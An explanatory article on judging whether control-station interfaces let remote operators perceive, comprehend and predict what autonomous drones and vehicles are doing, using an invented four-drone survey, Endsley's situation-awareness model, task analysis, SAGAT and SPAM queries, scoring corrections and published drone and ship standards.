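# Judging whether an interface lets operators perceive, comprehend and predict what autonomous vehicles are doing

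## What the test asks of an interface

In supervisory control, a human operator sets goals for a machine, monitors its progress and intervenes when necessary, while automation does the moment-to-moment control. Police forces, delivery firms and armies use some form of it to run drones and ground robots from a distance. The operator may sit hundreds of miles from the vehicles and knows them mostly through an interface, which consists of the screens, sounds and controls at the operator's station. One way to judge an interface is by whether its operators accurately perceive, comprehend and predict the vehicles' activity and the significant events around them. This is a test of situation awareness, the usual term in human factors research for a person's grasp of a changing situation.

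Suppose one operator supervises four survey drones. Drone A is flying as planned. Drone B has lost its radio link and started its programmed return. Drone C is replanning around airspace that has just closed, and drone D has too little battery for its remaining route. A plain map shows all four as small moving symbols, but the operator has to learn from the interface that only B, C and D need attention.

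The invented case uses a real ratio. In September 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas police department to oversee up to four drones at once. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an account by the drone's manufacturer, Skydio, lists twelve more public safety agencies with similar approvals in 2026.

### Supervising from a distance

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, adopts Thomas Sheridan's division of the operator's work into five roles, which usually occur in this order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Before take-off, the survey operator plans four routes and instructs each drone what to do if its link fails. During the flight, the operator monitors the drones and intervenes when D runs short. Afterwards, the operator learns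 to give D a bigger reserve. The interface matters most during monitoring, which consists almost entirely of reading it. Decisions made before take-off still matter then, because an operator who set B's return route an hour ago must remember it or be able to look it up.

How much the operator has to know depends on how much the automation decides. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts first and then informs the person as necessary, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. If drone C replans its route at level 5, the operator must judge the new route before C flies it, whereas at level 7 the operator must notice that the route has changed.

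Real jobs fall at different points on this scale. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a pilot at the delivery company Flytrex who watches up to ten drones over Dallas but flies none of them. When the wind rose seconds after one take-off, the pilot intervened and brought the drone back. Remote staff for driverless cars usually do less. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests from the cars but do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so their work falls short of full supervisory control. They still face the same problem, with less time to solve it, because an agent who receives a request has to build up a picture of a street that he or she was not watching a moment before. Some companies allow remote staff to do more. *Remote Back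 Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on letters from seven American companies and reports that Tesla's remote operators can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

The job is less well described at sea. *Human-machine interaction for unmanned surface systems* examined the human interfaces of 67 uncrewed surface platforms. It found that the research literature did not describe the human roles well and that nobody had yet determined what any role needs from an interface.

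None of these operators can sense the vehicle directly. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, lists cues that a pilot on board would notice without trying: the sound of hail on the fuselage, the smell of a fire, the feel of turbulence, the sight of ice on the windshield. A remote pilot has visual displays and perhaps a camera with a narrow "soda straw" view. One pilot told Hobbs's research group about an aircraft with a stuck throttle that failed to level off at its commanded altitude. The pilot, who would have felt the continued climb in a cockpit, was reading digital gauges over a delayed link and noticed only when the aircraft was 300 feet too high.

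A command takes around 100 milliseconds to reach an aircraft from a nearby ground antenna, and the reply takes about as long again. By satellite, the round trip can exceed a second. Even delays of less than 100 milliseconds impair manual tracking, which is why, as Hobbs explains, virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry some automation and the pilot becomes a supervisor. Links to road vehicles have similar lags. The companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. For a supervisor, stale information is a bigger problem than clumsy steering. If the displayed position is one second old, a drone flying at 15 metres a second has already moved 15 metres from it.

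Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages, and drone B passes through each of them. At first, B keeps obeying its last command while an onboard timer runs, so that brief dropouts don't send it home before it finishes its survey. When the timer expires, B starts its programmed procedure. Finally, the link is restored and control returns to the operator, who must make sure that no command entered during the outage now causes a sudden manoeuvre. An operator who sees only "link lost" cannot tell whether B is still surveying or already flying home. Hobbs found no published research on how best to keep pilots aware of the link's current and predicted state. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes a fallback for driverless trucks, which make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote specialist answers their request.

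Finally, the operator has to divide attention among several vehicles and often other tasks. In a 2009 experiment that Chen and colleagues review, participants had to detect and fire on targets, answer radio messages and look after a ground robot at the same time. Their performance fell when the workload grew too heavy. When the robot was partly autonomous, they could attend to the harder tasks and intervene only when necessary. In another experiment, the limit was 16 missiles per operator. Other studies found lower limits, and the number tends to fall as the vehicles need more manual control. Better automation raises this limit, but Cook and Smallman (2013) point out in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that future supervisors will have the same narrow attention and limited memory as today's operators of single vehicles.

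### Three levels of situation awareness

The three verbs in the test come from Mica Endsley, who gave situation awareness its first formal definition in 1988. She defined it as the perception of the elements in the environment within a span of time and space, the comprehension of their meaning, and the projection (prediction) of their status in the near future. Several researchers have objected to her model. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley attributes their objections to misunderstandings.

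Drone D shows how the levels differ. An operator who knows that D has 34% of its charge and nine kilometres of route left has perceived the relevant facts. An operator who comprehends them also knows that finishing the route and flying home would take 45%, so the plan has failed, although nothing has yet gone wrong in the air. The third level is prediction, which here means knowing that D will pass its point of no return in about four minutes and will then land itself in whatever field lies below.

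*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* sets out Endsley's classification of the errors at each level, which transfers easily from the operating theatre to the control station. At the level of perception, the interface may not show D's charge, or may show it in digits too faint to notice. The operator may also fail to look, misread the number, or read it correctly and forget it. Comprehension fails when the operator has a wrong or incomplete mental model (an internal picture of how the drone works), or relies on a default value, such as the reserve that D normally carries. Prediction fails when the operator extends the present trend too far, for example by assuming that D will keep using little power when it has been flying downwind and is about to turn round. A bigger battery icon would fix only some of these errors, which is a good reason to find out where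 an operator went wrong before redesigning anything.

Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* says that a person need not go through the levels in order, and drone B shows why. While B's link is down, an operator cannot perceive its current position. An operator who knows the return procedure and when it began can still use understanding and prediction to work out roughly where B is and when it should reappear. Expectations also affect where operators look. For example, one who has heard about the airspace closure looks at C to see whether it turns. An operator may therefore answer a question about a drone's present state wrongly and still answer correctly about its next move, so success at one level is poor evidence about another.

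### The wording of the test

"Accurately" means that the operator's belief, however confident, matches ground truth, the independently recorded state of the vehicles and their surroundings. Hobbs mentions a remote pilot who was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down. Judging accuracy also requires a tolerance and a time. Knowing D's charge to within five percentage points may be enough for a survey, and a belief about B's position that was correct two minutes ago may be badly wrong now.

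On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, establishes that the answer was wrong but does not determine the probable cause.

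To "perceive" something, an operator has to notice it, and having it on the screen does not guarantee that. The altitude of the climbing aircraft was on a gauge, but the pilot took it in late. To "comprehend" is to connect such readings with one another and with the goal of the mission, as when the operator sees that C's odd new heading and the closed airspace are related. To "predict" is to anticipate the near future only, and a person who perceives everything clearly can still fail to do it. Another of the pilots Hobbs quotes put an aircraft into a holding pattern and watched it turn the opposite way from the one intended. The pilot overrode it and commanded the hold again, and the aircraft made the same wrong turn. The pilot saw at once what the aircraft was doing but had not correctly predicted what the command would make it do.

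"Activity" covers what a vehicle is doing and its automation's current goal. C's activity includes its position, its heading, its mode (the setting that determines how the automation behaves) and the route it is about to adopt. "Significant events" are changes that should alter what the operator believes, decides or does, and testers must name them for each mission before the test begins. Many happen outside the vehicle, such as a gust of wind, a closed block of airspace or a stop arm swinging out from a bus. The events must be significant because an operator who keeps interrupting drone A's normal flight to investigate nonexistent trouble also has a false picture of what is happening.

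The test concerns what operators understand, so its result applies to an interface only as used by particular people for particular tasks. With Skydio's software, for example, a pilot on an emergency call watches one scene while a fresh drone flies in to replace one with a low battery. On an inspection, the same pilot may start four programmed flights and supervise their progress. The pilot needs to know different things in each job, so a good result for inspections would not establish much about emergency calls. Experience also matters, since an experienced pilot may read a "snowy" camera picture as a warning that the link is about to fail, while a newcomer sees only a bad picture.

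The Austin incident shows that an operator's wrong belief may have causes other than the display. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence, whether a slow link had delivered an outdated picture, and why the car followed unsafe advice. The fault could lie in the agent's preparation, the link or the automation rather than in the display. A test that records only wrong answers cannot separate these possibilities, so it must also specify the operators, their training and the condition of the link.

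### What the test does not measure

Usability is easily mistaken for situation awareness. A map might show every drone moving smoothly along its route by filling in positions whenever data are missing. B's symbol could then continue along the survey line for minutes after B had turned for home. Operators would probably find this map pleasant and easy to learn, but it would mislead them about the one drone they cannot reach. Asking experts which display they like doesn't solve this problem. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about tasks and future automation, but deliberately avoided asking which displays they preferred, because earlier research had shown how limited intuitions about displays are.

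Trust is a willingness to rely on the automation, and people can rely on it even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Manzey and others in which an automated aid helped participants diagnose faults in a simulated system. The aid improved performance overall, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it. An interface that persuaded operators to trust drone C's replanning might likewise lead them to rely on it without finding out where C was going.

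Workload, the mental effort that a task demands, is also distinct from awareness. Too much of it reduces awareness, as in the experiment with the ground robot. Low workload doesn't guarantee awareness either, since an operator who reports it may not have looked at D for ten minutes. At the highest level of automation the operator only watches, and Chen and colleagues warn that this can lead to complacency and error.

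A mission can also succeed when its operators lack awareness, or fail when they have it. Hobbs quotes a crew whose lost-link procedure was valid at take-off but was not updated as the flight progressed. At one point, it would have sent the aircraft through terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The link happened to hold, and the next crew found the error at the handover. The flight succeeded, although for part of it the first crew did not know what their aircraft would do if the link failed. The survey operator, by contrast, could understand exactly how little battery D has left and still lose the drone because there is nowhere safe to land.

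## Deciding what the operator must know

An operator can't know everything about four drones and doesn't need to. Drone D alone may report its position, charge, motor temperatures and camera settings several times a second, and most of those numbers don't affect any decision. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) describe situation awareness as knowing what is critical to the task and using that knowledge to look ahead. They report that many military systems have to maintain or improve situation awareness, although testers have no standard way of measuring it. Before it can be measured, somebody has to write down what the operator must know, how precisely and by when.

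### From goals to facts

Goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley described in 1993, is a method for drawing up that list. It begins with structured interviews in which analysts ask people who know the job what they are trying to achieve and what they would want to know, rather than which screens they look at. An expert who has always worked without a wind reading may not think to ask for one. For the survey, the analysts would look for operators who have dealt with a lost link or a low battery, as well as those with many hours of uneventful operation.

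The analysts then arrange the goals in a hierarchy. The survey operator's main goal might be to photograph the whole site and bring all four drones home. The narrower goals beneath it might include keeping every drone out of closed airspace and landing each one with some charge in reserve.

Under each goal, the analysts list the decisions the operator has to make. These are easiest to write as questions, such as "Can D finish its route and still get home?" and "If it can't, when does it have to turn back?"

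Finally, they work out what information each decision needs at each level of situation awareness. It helps to start with prediction and work backwards. To decide whether D can finish, the operator has to predict how much charge it will have left on the way home. That prediction depends on comprehending that D's charge won't cover both the rest of the route and the flight back, which depends on perceiving the charge, the distance left and the wind. They drop any fact that supports no decision, however prominently the current interface displays it.

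Green and colleagues warn that the analysis takes a long time, though testers can sometimes reuse an earlier one for the same role. It also relies on experts, and a new kind of job may not have any. Drury, Riek and Rackliffe faced this problem in *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* in 2006, when few people flew several drones at once. They watched and interviewed operators of single drones, drew on their earlier studies of people directing several ground robots, and flew their own drones, including two at once.

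Drury and colleagues produced a general list of what a drone's operator must understand. It covers where the drone is and soon will be in relation to the ground, other aircraft and any targets, along with the nearby weather and the drone's health, mission and progress. It also includes the drone's logic, such as a programmed return after a lost link, and how far the operator can trust the data. The list is a good check on the interviews, because experts who have flown only one drone at a time might never mention, for example, that drone C's new route could cross drone A's. Drury and colleagues imagine an operator who knows exactly where a drone is above the ground but hasn't realised that it is about to hit another one. They would rate this operator as aware of the terrain but not of other aircraft, which is more useful to a designer than a single middling score.

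Operators need some facts even when nothing is going wrong. The controls of the Desert Hawk, a small battery-powered military drone, work differently depending on which camera it carries, so its operator must always know the camera type. Each role needs its own list of required facts, since an air traffic controller needs to know where the drone is going but not which camera it carries.

### Coactive design

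Coactive design, which roboticist Matthew Johnson set out in 2014, starts instead from the work that people and machines do together. For each task, the designer identifies what each party needs from the other. Observability means each can find out the relevant parts of the other's state. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and directability means each can influence what the other does. Fout and Ploski (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, apply these ideas to a US Marine fireteam that includes a robot, and to the larger units above it.

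The two methods give different results for drone C. Goal-directed task analysis establishes that the operator must know C's new route, the reason for it and where it leads. Coactive design adds that C's software must have the boundary of the closed airspace and any limits the operator has set, and that the operator needs a command to make C hover while they examine the route. Drury and colleagues' list similarly covers both what the operator must know and the commands and constraints that each drone must have.

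Goal-directed task analysis gives the more convenient list for testing situation awareness, because each entry is something an operator either knows or doesn't. However, it can miss a fault that coactive design reveals. An operator may understand D's predicament perfectly but have no quick way to call it back. The three levels of situation awareness don't cover directability, so a tester who finds such a fault should record it as a problem with the controls rather than lower the operator's awareness score.

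### Tolerances, deadlines and ground truth

A required fact isn't ready for testing until it has a tolerance, a deadline and a source of ground truth.

The tolerance depends on the decision. D needs 45% charge to finish and has 34%, so an operator would have to overestimate its charge by 11 percentage points before wrongly concluding that it could finish. A tolerance of five points is well below that and leaves some room for error in the 45% figure.

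The deadline is the last moment when the knowledge is still useful. Drone D will pass its point of no return in four minutes. If choosing a response, sending it and seeing D turn can take up to a minute, the operator must understand the problem within three minutes. An operator who correctly understands it after three and a half minutes may still lose the drone.

Ground truth has to come from a source other than the display under test. This is hardest for drone B, because the control station receives nothing from it while the link is down. The testers would have to fit B with a separate tracker that stores its own data, and read that data after B lands.

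The table applies this reasoning to all four drones. The numbers are invented, and B's onboard timer is assumed to run for 30 seconds. Each deadline runs from when the fact becomes true, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Drone | Level | What the operator must know | Tolerance | Deadline | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Perceive | A is on its planned survey line | 50 metres | Belief never more than 2 minutes old | Separate tracker on A |
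| A | Comprehend | A needs no action | None | Belief never more than 2 minutes old | Tracker, battery meter and flight plan |
| A | Predict | When A will finish | 2 minutes | 5 minutes before it finishes | Actual finishing time |
| B | Perceive | B's radio link is down | None | 10 seconds | Radio log at the ground antenna |
| B | Comprehend | B's timer has expired and it is flying home | None | 30 seconds | B's onboard recorder |
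| B | Predict | When B will arrive | 1 minute | 2 minutes before it arrives | Separate tracker on B |
| C | Perceive | C has left its original route | None | 20 seconds | Separate tracker on C |
| C | Comprehend | C turned because the airspace ahead has closed | None | 1 minute | Closure notice and C's planning log |
| C | Predict | Which side of the closed area C will pass | None | 30 seconds before its next turn | C's planning log and tracker |
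| D | Perceive | D has 34% of its charge | 5 percentage points | 3 minutes | Calibrated battery meter |
| D | Comprehend | D cannot finish its route and get home | None | 3 minutes | Calculation from charge, distance and wind |
| D | Predict | When D will pass its point of no return | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | The same calculation |

Nothing is happening to drone A, so two of its deadlines limit how long the operator can rely on their last check. An operator who last checked A ten minutes ago may be right that it is fine, but only by luck. For D's last row, the testers must calculate when D would have reached the point of no return, because an operator who predicts that point correctly will probably recall D before it gets there.

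The deadlines also depend on the level of automation. C's 20-second deadline is for noticing a turn that C has already begun, so it would make no sense if C had to wait for approval before turning. A team that changes the level of automation has to go through the table again.

### Which changes count as events

Testers can also use the questions from the task analysis to identify significant events. An event is significant if a well-informed operator would answer any of those questions differently after it. A fall in D's charge from 80% to 79% changes no answer. If the wind changes so that D needs more energy than it has, the answer to "Can D finish?" changes, even if no warning appears. A two-second dropout in B's link doesn't change where B is going, but the expiry of its timer does.

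Operators can easily overlook an expected event that doesn't happen. If B is due back in radio range by 14:10 and hasn't reappeared by 14:12, the operator should start worrying, even though no reading on the screen has changed.

For each event, the testers write down when it begins and ends and what the operator should believe or do as a result. They should also include harmless changes, such as a routine turn by drone A, to find out whether operators react to every change.

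The testers must fix the list before the first trial, because afterwards they will know which events the operators missed. Suppose operators notice seven events out of ten. If the design team then decides, perhaps sincerely, that two of the missed events were too minor to matter, the score rises from 70% to almost 88% without any change to the interface. Widening a tolerance after the trial has the same effect. The testers also need the list in advance because they can't score an event that the recording equipment wasn't set up to capture. Real flights will still produce unplanned events, such as gusts, which the testers can report separately.

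### Three places where the error can enter

An operator's belief about a vehicle comes at the end of a chain. The vehicle estimates its own state from its sensors, the interface displays some version of that estimate, and the operator forms a belief from the display. An error can enter at each step. The sensing gap is the difference between the world and the vehicle's estimate. The display gap separates that estimate from what the screen shows, and the understanding gap separates the screen from what the operator believes. For a number such as D's charge, the gaps add up:

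belief − truth = (estimate − truth) + (display − estimate) + (belief − display)

Suppose D has 34% of its charge left. Its ageing battery gauge reads 40%, the screen has frozen on an earlier reading of 46%, and the operator misremembers that as 50%. Of the 16-point error, 6 points come from sensing, 6 from the display and 4 from understanding. The operator therefore thinks D has more than the 45% it needs. Better training might remove the last 4 points, but the operator would still believe 46% and make the same mistake. Repairing either the gauge or the screen would lower the belief to 44%, just enough to change the decision.

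Errors can also cancel out. If the gauge reads 6 points too high and an experienced operator habitually subtracts 6, the operator's belief is correct. A test that recorded only beliefs would pass this system, but the next operator, who trusted the gauge, would overestimate by 6 points.

To locate a fault, the testers therefore have to record all four quantities on a common clock: the truth from independent instruments, the vehicle's estimate from its log, the display from a screen recording, and the operator's belief from answers to queries during the trial. Without a common clock, a difference of a few seconds between recordings can look like an error or hide one.

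For facts that aren't numbers, the testers look for where in the chain the answer changes. If B's log records the return home but the gap-filling map still shows B surveying, the display is at fault, not the operator who believes it. A recording of the agent's screen would also help explain the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, by showing whether the flashing lights and stop arms were visible when the agent looked.

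### What published requirements ask for

Several bodies have published regulations or standards that set requirements for control stations. A designer can look there for the facts an operator must know, but few of the requirements include a tolerance or a deadline.

In *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Hobbs and Shively describe NASA's work on guidelines for civilian drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The method resembles goal-directed task analysis, but it starts from the pilot's tasks instead of goals. For example, "Monitor and control status of links" includes the smaller task of staying aware of the link's strength and quality. To do that, the pilot may need displays of signal strength and the geographical limits of coverage. The designers consider whether to use text, graphics or sound, and when to warn of an impending loss of the link, only after they have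 identified these needs.

They also require every guideline to be "assessable", so that someone can evaluate whether an interface meets the guideline's intent. Some guidelines name a task the pilot must be able to perform, such as turning to a given heading when a controller asks, and may specify a speed or accuracy. Others name information the interface must provide and leave its form to the designer. None is mandatory. They also assume that flights will not be autonomous under normal conditions, an assumption that fits the survey operator's job poorly.

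In *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*, Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017) drew up minimum information requirements for fixed-wing drones heavier than 55 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the work. They used earlier literature and an analysis of the pilot's tasks to build a database of possible information items, then sorted the items by how readily available each should be and by who or what could change it. Experienced pilots then reviewed the items and worked through storyboards of three flights.

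The pilots judged that most of the work needed much the same information as flying a crewed aircraft, with some additions. Control stations should show terrain, obstacles near the ground and the drone's altitude above the ground. During taxi, take-off and landing, they should also show the drone's position on a moving map. They should support plans for a lost link or degraded position reports. When shown the storyboards, the pilots sometimes gave opinions that contradicted the earlier recommendations, and the team revised its list. This is a good reason to test even an expert's list with people who have a specific flight to think about. Pankok and colleagues call the work a very early stage of design and ask for simulations with real operators to validate it.

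The standards body ASTM International is working on something closer to a common minimum, the *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, which will set requirements for control stations whose crew cannot see their automated aircraft. It leaves operations with several drones to other documents, so it won't specify what the survey operator must know about A, B, C and D together.

The FAA's rules are about to change. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would make such flights routine. On 3 December 2026, Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final version was still under federal review, with a deadline of 7 December, so the proposal remains the latest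 public text.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists the main subjects of the proposal, including operations, manufacturing, separation from other aircraft, security and record-keeping, but has no separate item for what operators understand from their displays. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, companies with the higher class of approval would appoint a "flight coordinator" to oversee individual flights, who would not need a pilot's certificate. A trial that recruited only licensed pilots could therefore overestimate how well an interface works, because pilots may fill in from experience what the display leaves out.

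The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code is non-mandatory and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

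IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines situational awareness much as Endsley does, but applies the term to machines as well as people. An autonomous navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness" by monitoring its surroundings and predicting what will happen. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness. The system can have this awareness when the operator doesn't, since a ship's sensors could miss very little while its remote operator, looking at a cluttered screen, had no idea what the ship was about to do.

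The code's examples of alerts would make a good first draft of a list of significant events. They include a ship entering a fallback state (a predefined safe condition, such as B's return home), a ship that cannot enter one, a critical system about to exceed the conditions it was designed for, and power failures in the control centre. The number of vehicles also matters under the code. If a centre approved to control one ship wants to add another, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

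### Which requirements are testable as worded

A requirement is testable as worded if two testers could reach the same verdict without inventing a number or definition. This matters wherever approval depends on showing compliance. In Canada, for instance, a military drone project must agree on a "basis of certification", a set of requirements against which it can show compliance, before the aircraft receives its airworthiness clearance. *UAS GCS Human Systems Integration (HSI) Guidance* (Stewart, 2014) assembles the human factors part of such a basis for control stations, using a NATO airworthiness standard as one of its sources.

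Testers can check several of the published requirements. They can put a ship into a fallback state and see whether it notifies its remote operators, as it should under the IMO code. Under the same code, stations handling alerts from several ships should be able to organise them by ship, and operators should keep logged data for at least 30 days. Testers can see at a glance whether a drone's control station shows altitude above the ground, as Pankok and colleagues recommend. Hobbs and Shively give the example of an alert when communication with the aircraft is lost, which testers can check by cutting the link.

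All of these requirements concern what the equipment does. An interface could meet them all while its operators missed the alert, misread the altitude or never looked at the log. The requirements about the operator's understanding are much vaguer. "Ample time and sufficient information" could mean ten seconds and a map or ten minutes and a full briefing. Under the IMO code, software should also give operators "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information". These are sensible aims, but none has a threshold. NASA's task of maintaining awareness of link strength and quality doesn't specify how weak the signal must get before the pilot has to notice, or how soon the pilot must do so.

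Testers can fix such wording with entries from a table like the one for the four drones. For drone B, "sufficient information to establish situational awareness" might become "Within 30 seconds of the timer's expiry, the operator can state that B has stopped surveying and is flying home."

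## Asking operators what they know

The most direct way to find out whether an operator knows that a drone is flying home is to ask, but asking can affect the result. The operator can look up the answer if the screen stays on, but has to rely on memory if it goes dark. In both cases, answering takes attention away from the drones.

Researchers mostly use two methods to ask operators what they know. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, testers pause a simulation and hide the displays before asking questions. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Frank Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, testers ask questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible.

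*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 earlier reviews and identifies 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, from questionnaires to brain recordings. Most had little supporting evidence. SAGAT had the most evidence that it measures awareness rather than something else, and the paper suggests it as the best current practice, although it is awkward to use.

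### Stopping the simulation

Before a SAGAT trial, the testers turn the required facts from their task analysis into queries. For drone D they might ask, "Which drones, if any, cannot finish their routes and get home?" That is better than "Can D get home?", which hints that something is wrong with D. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a query should concern only things that matter to the operator's awareness, be clear, leave no room for opinion and have an answer that testers can easily mark right or wrong. "Is D in danger?" leaves room for opinion, because two competent operators could disagree about what counts as danger.

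After some practice with the format, the operator starts supervising the simulated drones. At a moment the operator can't predict, the simulation stops and the displays go blank. The operator answers questions about the situation just before the stop, and the testers score the answers against the simulator's record of where every drone was and what it was doing. The displays then return and the flight continues from the same point. A trial may include several freezes.

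An operator who expects a freeze can memorise the screen just before it, which is one reason to stop at random intervals, as Green and colleagues describe. Random questions during the task also pick up differences better than questions saved for the end. But purely random freezes might miss D's crisis or come too early in it. The operator has three minutes to realise that D can't get home, and D passes its point of no return after four, so an operator who doesn't know after one minute hasn't missed the deadline yet. The testers can instead stop at a random moment in the fourth minute. They should put other freezes in quiet periods, so that a freeze doesn't itself suggest trouble.

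A freeze shows whether an operator knows something, but not when they learned it. If the timing matters, testers can stop different operators at different moments. Suppose 30% of one group know about D when stopped after one minute, and 80% of another group know when stopped after three. Then about half of all operators learn about D in those two minutes, and a fifth miss the three-minute deadline.

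SAGAT relies on memory because the screen is dark during the questions. Endsley reported in 1995 that pilots could answer queries for five or six minutes after a freeze without their answers getting noticeably worse, so forgetting is probably a minor problem. A more serious problem is that a good interface can make remembering unnecessary. If D's charge is always visible in large digits, an operator has little reason to memorise "34%", and will lose marks for not knowing it. The query about whether D can get home is fairer, because an operator who doesn't have that fact in mind has no reason to act.

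SAGAT also requires pausing the task, which isn't possible with real aircraft and traffic. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, give this as a reason for investigating brain recordings, which don't interrupt the operator. For military trials, Green and colleagues suggest a separate exercise of less than a day, in which some participants answer queries during planned pauses. They also propose scoring the reports that soldiers already have to send about the enemy and the surroundings, by how many of the known facts they contain, how accurate they are and how quickly they arrive. Nobody has validated this idea, but it would suit the survey. If the operator had to radio a colleague about every lost link, the testers could compare those messages with what actually happened, without asking extra questions.

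### Asking while the drones keep flying

In a SPAM trial, a light or tone signals that a question is waiting. The operator accepts the question at a quiet moment, reads or hears it, and answers with the displays still on and the drones still flying. The testers record whether the answer is right and how long it took. They can also record how long the operator waited before accepting, which gives a rough idea of workload.

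The main score is the response time for correct answers. If the question is "Which drone has the least charge?", an operator who already knows might answer in 1.5 seconds. One who doesn't know but looks straight at the battery panel might take 3 seconds, and one who has to search the whole screen might take 9. All three give the same correct answer, "D", and differ only in response time. SPAM therefore gives an operator credit for knowing where to look, which SAGAT does not. This is reasonable for a job that consists largely of reading a screen.

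However, a correct answer after 3 seconds doesn't show that the operator would have checked D without being asked. The question may have been the operator's first reason in ten minutes to look. Asking also makes the operator aware of D's battery, so the testers can no longer find out whether the interface would have drawn attention to it. They can reduce this problem by asking about D in some flights and not in others.

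The questions also add to the operator's workload. If one arrives while an operator is replanning C's route and worrying about B, the operator may do worse at all three tasks. Letting operators choose when to answer is less disruptive but biases the sample, because they will put off questions when they are busiest, which is when a poor interface is most likely to cause problems. Testers should therefore report how many questions went unanswered and what was happening at the time.

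Response time can be misleading when operators trade accuracy for speed. Suppose operators' correct answers take an average of 2.1 seconds with a new map and 2.8 seconds with the old one, but only 70% of their answers are correct with the new map, compared with 95% with the old one. The new map ranks higher on response time, but anybody choosing a map for real flights would prefer the old one.

The choice between the methods depends on the fact being tested. The operator must have B's return and D's shortage of charge in mind before anything prompts a search, so SAGAT fits them better. SPAM suits facts the operator needs only occasionally and can look up, such as when A will finish. A team that wants to use both methods can do so in separate flights.

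### From answers to scores

Raw scores on multiple-choice queries are too high, because people sometimes guess correctly. Suppose operators know the answer to a proportion *k* of the queries and guess at random on the rest. If each query has *m* options, the proportion they get right is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

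Correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% on four-option queries and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40% on yes-or-no queries. A team that compares raw scores across the two formats can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which facts operators know best.

The correction assumes that operators who don't know the answer choose at random, but a misleading display breaks this assumption. If the gap-filling map shows B still surveying, most operators will confidently choose "surveying", and perhaps 10% will choose "flying home". The corrected score is then (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −20%. Testers shouldn't round this up to zero, because a score well below chance is a strong sign that something is misleading operators, which is worse than leaving them ignorant.

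Operators can also score well by guessing the usual answer. If nothing is wrong with a drone in eight freezes out of ten, an operator who always answers "no problem" scores 80% without looking at the screen. The testers need enough freezes in which the usual answer is wrong.

Operators can also raise their scores by claiming too much. One who reports that all four drones need attention correctly names B, C and D, but also raises a false alarm about A. Saner and colleagues (2009), who studied a military rescue exercise, suggest that many scoring methods overstate awareness in similar ways because they don't account for errors in how much information is relevant or how accurately people know it. The researchers calculated scores that allow for both.

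Even a properly corrected total can hide what a designer needs to know. The table gives invented results for two interfaces.

| Level | Interface 1 | Interface 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 90% | 70% |
| Comprehension | 70% | 70% |
| Prediction | 50% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Operators of the first interface notice nearly everything but often can't work out what will happen next. A line showing where each drone is heading might help them. The second interface may simply have digits that are hard to read. Green and colleagues describe a real case in which people monitoring an automated system comprehended the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. A single total score would not have shown that the weakness was in comprehension.

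Results for each query matter for the same reason. If every operator knows the charge of drones A, B and C but nobody knows D's, the average score is 75%, which looks acceptable even though the operators could lose D to a flat battery.

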